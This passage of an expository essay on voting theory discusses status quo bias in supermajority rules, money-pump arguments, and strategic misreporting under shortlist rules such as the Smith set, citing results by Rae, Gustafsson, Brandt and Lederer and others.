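The nine-vote procedure itself treats all items alike. If every voter swapped A and B on their ballot, A and B would swap places in the result. The bias appears only when the group treats a gap as a decision to change nothing. If B is the current item, three voters are enough to keep it, while replacing it with A takes nine votes.

Political scientists have long made this criticism of supermajority rules. Douglas Rae argued in 1969 that simple majority rule best serves a person who does not know which side they will be on. Suppose each of eleven members is equally likely to support or oppose any proposed change, independently of the others. A member then gets the result they want 62 per cent of the time if a change needs six votes, 52 per cent if it needs nine, and barely more than half the time if it needs all eleven.

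In *Counting the Many*, Melissa Schwartzberg objects that supermajority rules bias a group's judgements. Anthony McGann argues that these rules protect only minorities who like things as they are. A minority that suffers under existing arrangements needs more allies to change them than it would under majority rule. He also sees an advantage in majority cycles, because a losing group can always hope to split the winning coalition with a new proposal.

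Rae's calculation treats an unwanted change and a blocked improvement as equally bad. A group might reasonably demand more agreement before an irreversible step, such as demolishing a building. But this is a reason to protect a particular item, and the group should state it openly rather than rely on an agreement requirement that applies to every item.

The criticism applies wherever a gap in the ranking triggers a default. It does not apply to a ranking that people only read. If a magazine leaves two law schools unranked relative to each other, neither gains from the gap. Besides a law or a building, the default can be the behavior of a language model before training. In the standard training method, two answers with equal rewards keep the relative odds that the original model gave them, so those odds act as the status quo.

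### Trading in a circle

Another objection is that anyone with incomplete preferences can make a series of trades that leaves them worse off. It relies on the same kind of gaps in their preferences as the small-improvement argument.

Suppose a council has adopted A+, the slightly cheaper version of plan A. The nine-vote ranking does not compare B with either A+ or A, so a new chair may replace A+ with B, and the next chair may replace B with A. The council then has A, although all eleven voters prefer A+ and neither chair has gone against the ranking. This is called a money pump, because a trader could charge a small fee for each swap.

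The gaps permit these swaps but do not require them. Johan Gustafsson, who defends the argument in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), thinks it is bad enough that a person could lose in this way while making only permissible choices. One reply is that people can take into account what they have given up. Someone who traded away A+ can refuse A, because A is worse than something they could have kept. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen developed a rule of this kind that compares whole plans, and showed that people with incomplete preferences can use it to avoid such losses.

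Gustafsson's argument excludes this reply because it relies on the principle that what it is rational to choose now depends only on what can still happen. A person who has B and once had A+ faces the same future as one who started with B, so both should be free to take A.

This principle is plausible for a single person but less compelling for a council, which already keeps minutes and follows earlier decisions. The council could adopt a rule against choosing any item that it ranks below one it has given up. But the rule would bind new members to choices they did not make, and it might prevent them from adopting A long after A+ has stopped being available.

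A group that ranks every pair by majority can also end up worse off. Six voters prefer C to A+, nine prefer B to C, and seven prefer A to B. Majority votes can therefore lead the council from A+ to C, then to B and finally to A, which everyone likes less than A+. Majority rule requires each of these swaps, whereas the partial order only allows its two swaps. Kemeny's rule prevents the loss, but only by overruling the six voters who prefer C to A+.

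A group could also swap only when its ranking places the new item above the current one. If the ranking is transitive, the group can then never end up with an item it ranks below the one it started with. But this policy favours the status quo, so the group has to weigh that bias against the risk of trading in a circle. The rule based on past choices is less restrictive, because a council that starts with B can still choose A.

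### What counts as a successful lie

The order of votes and the default affect what happens after people have voted. Voters may also misreport their preferences. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem of the 1970s covers rules that always choose one winner from at least three items. If every item can win under such a rule and no voter can ever gain by misreporting, the rule has a dictator.

This theorem does not apply to a procedure that returns a shortlist, but shortlists make a gain harder to define. Someone may rank A above B and B above C yet have no clear preference between B for certain and a shortlist of A and C.

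Duggan and Schwartz (2000), in *Strategic manipulability without resoluteness or shared beliefs*, let voters hold almost any beliefs about the final choice. Their example is the American presidential election of 1824, which the House of Representatives had to decide and whose result surprised some voters more than others. They count a lie as successful if it would help an extreme optimist or an extreme pessimist. It helps the optimist if the shortlist it produces contains something better than everything on the old one, and the pessimist if the old shortlist contained something worse than everything on the new one.

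They prove that with at least three items, no rule can make all such lies impossible and also meet three further conditions:

- Every item makes the shortlist for some set of ballots.
- No voter's favourite is always the sole winner.
- If all voters submit the same ranking, the shortlist has one item, and it still has one if a single voter swaps the top two.

With eleven voters, the last condition requires a single winner when ten agree on the best item and one prefers the runner-up. The strong Pareto rule violates this condition because one objector can put both items on the shortlist. The Smith set meets all three conditions, so under it some voter can sometimes gain by lying.

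In the election, if one CABD voter submits ACBD instead, A beats C by 6 votes to 5 and becomes the Condorcet winner, so the Smith set shrinks from A, B and C to A alone. The voter is better off if they are a pessimist who feared that the group would choose B, but they have given up any chance of C, their favourite.

Pini and colleagues extend the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to voters who may leave some items unranked. They prove that if every item can win alone and no lie succeeds, at least one voter always has one of their top items on the shortlist. This voter is again a weak dictator, but that is less worrying than it sounds because every voter is one under the strong Pareto rule. The requirement that no lie succeeds is also demanding, since they count a lie as successful if a voter who cannot compare X with Y casts a false ballot that adds X to a shortlist that contained only Y.

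### When honesty is safe

Felix Brandt and Patrick Lederer reach a more favourable result in *Characterizing the Top Cycle via Strategyproofness* with a more cautious test, attributed to Peter Fishburn. A lie succeeds only if the voter prefers every added item to everything on the old shortlist, and everything on the new shortlist to every removed item. The CABD voter's lie fails this test because it removes C and keeps A, which the voter likes less than C.

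They show that under this test, no lie can succeed against the Smith set. Suppose a false ballot shortens the list. The lie succeeds only if the voter prefers every remaining item to every removed one. But then an honest ballot already ranks the remaining items above the removed ones, so lying cannot give them more support. If they beat the removed items after the lie, they also did so before it, and the honest result would already have been the shorter list. A similar argument covers lies that add items. The result also holds for groups of liars, since at least one member will fail to gain.

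Brandt and Lederer prove that, among rules that meet three conditions, the Smith set is the only one that is safe from lies under Fishburn's test. The rules must use only the margins in the pairwise counts, be able to return any possible shortlist, and give the same result if every voter is duplicated.

If a group removes unanimously inferior items before it computes the Smith set, it keeps them out of the set and members can still safely report their true preferences, which is not the case if it removes the items afterwards.

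Brandt and Lederer also show that the result holds when the Smith set is defined with a fixed supermajority requirement instead of majority rule. When all voters submit strict rankings, this extended result covers the top tier of Selective Preference Aggregation at any dissent level chosen in advance.

It does not cover the undominated items of a simple nine-vote rule. Suppose six voters rank three items XYZ, one ranks them XZY, two ZXY and two YZX. Nine prefer X to Y, but only eight prefer Y to Z and seven prefer X to Z, so X and Z are both undominated. If the XZY voter submits XYZ instead, Y gains its ninth vote against Z, and X becomes the only undominated item. This removes Z and keeps the voter's favourite, so it counts as a success under both tests. A tiered ranking with the same agreement requirement would put all three items in one tier either way.

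Honest voting under the Smith set or the top tier is therefore safe if:

- every voter strictly ranks all the items, with no ties or missing answers
- voters care only about which item the group finally chooses
- nobody can predict how the group will choose from the shortlist
- voters lie only if they cannot lose by it, whatever that final step turns out to be

The guarantee fails if voters can rank items as equal. Suppose one voter considers X and Y equally good and both better than Z, another ranks the items XZY, and a third ranks them ZYX. X beats Z, Z beats Y, and X and Y tie, so the Smith set contains all three. If the first voter pretends to prefer X to Y, X wins alone. This eliminates Z, and the voter loses nothing because they like X and Y equally. The same lie works on a tiered ranking at a dissent level of one third. That method counts indifference as an objection, so voters can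 gain by claiming preferences they don't have.

*On the Indecisiveness of Kelly-Strategyproof Social Choice Functions* (2021) shows that other rules cannot easily avoid this problem. When voters may state ties, any rule that lets every item win alone and under which no voter can gain by lying must sometimes shortlist an item that loses to every other item by majority. The proof uses an even more cautious test for comparing shortlists, named after Jerry Kelly. As Brandt (2010) describes it in *Set-Monotonicity Implies Kelly-Strategyproofness*, a voter prefers one shortlist to another only if they prefer everything on the first to everything on the second, although an item may appear on both.

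These cautious tests protect honesty by assuming that voters have incomplete preferences over shortlists. *Manipulation of social choice correspondences under incomplete information* (2025) points out that Kelly's test gives each voter only a partial order of the possible shortlists. With three items, there are seven possible shortlists, and the test leaves 7 of the 21 pairs uncompared. A voter who can compare those remaining pairs may gain by lying.

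Voters can often fill these gaps if they know how the group will make its final choice. If the CABD voters know that the chair will pick B from a shortlist of A, B and C, one of them can submit ACBD and get A instead. An announced lottery can have the same effect. Suppose one of these voters values C at 10, A at 9 and B at 0. An even draw among the three is worth 6.3 on average, while the false ballot secures A, worth 9. Announcing the final step in advance, so that nobody can rig it later, therefore gives voters a reason to lie.
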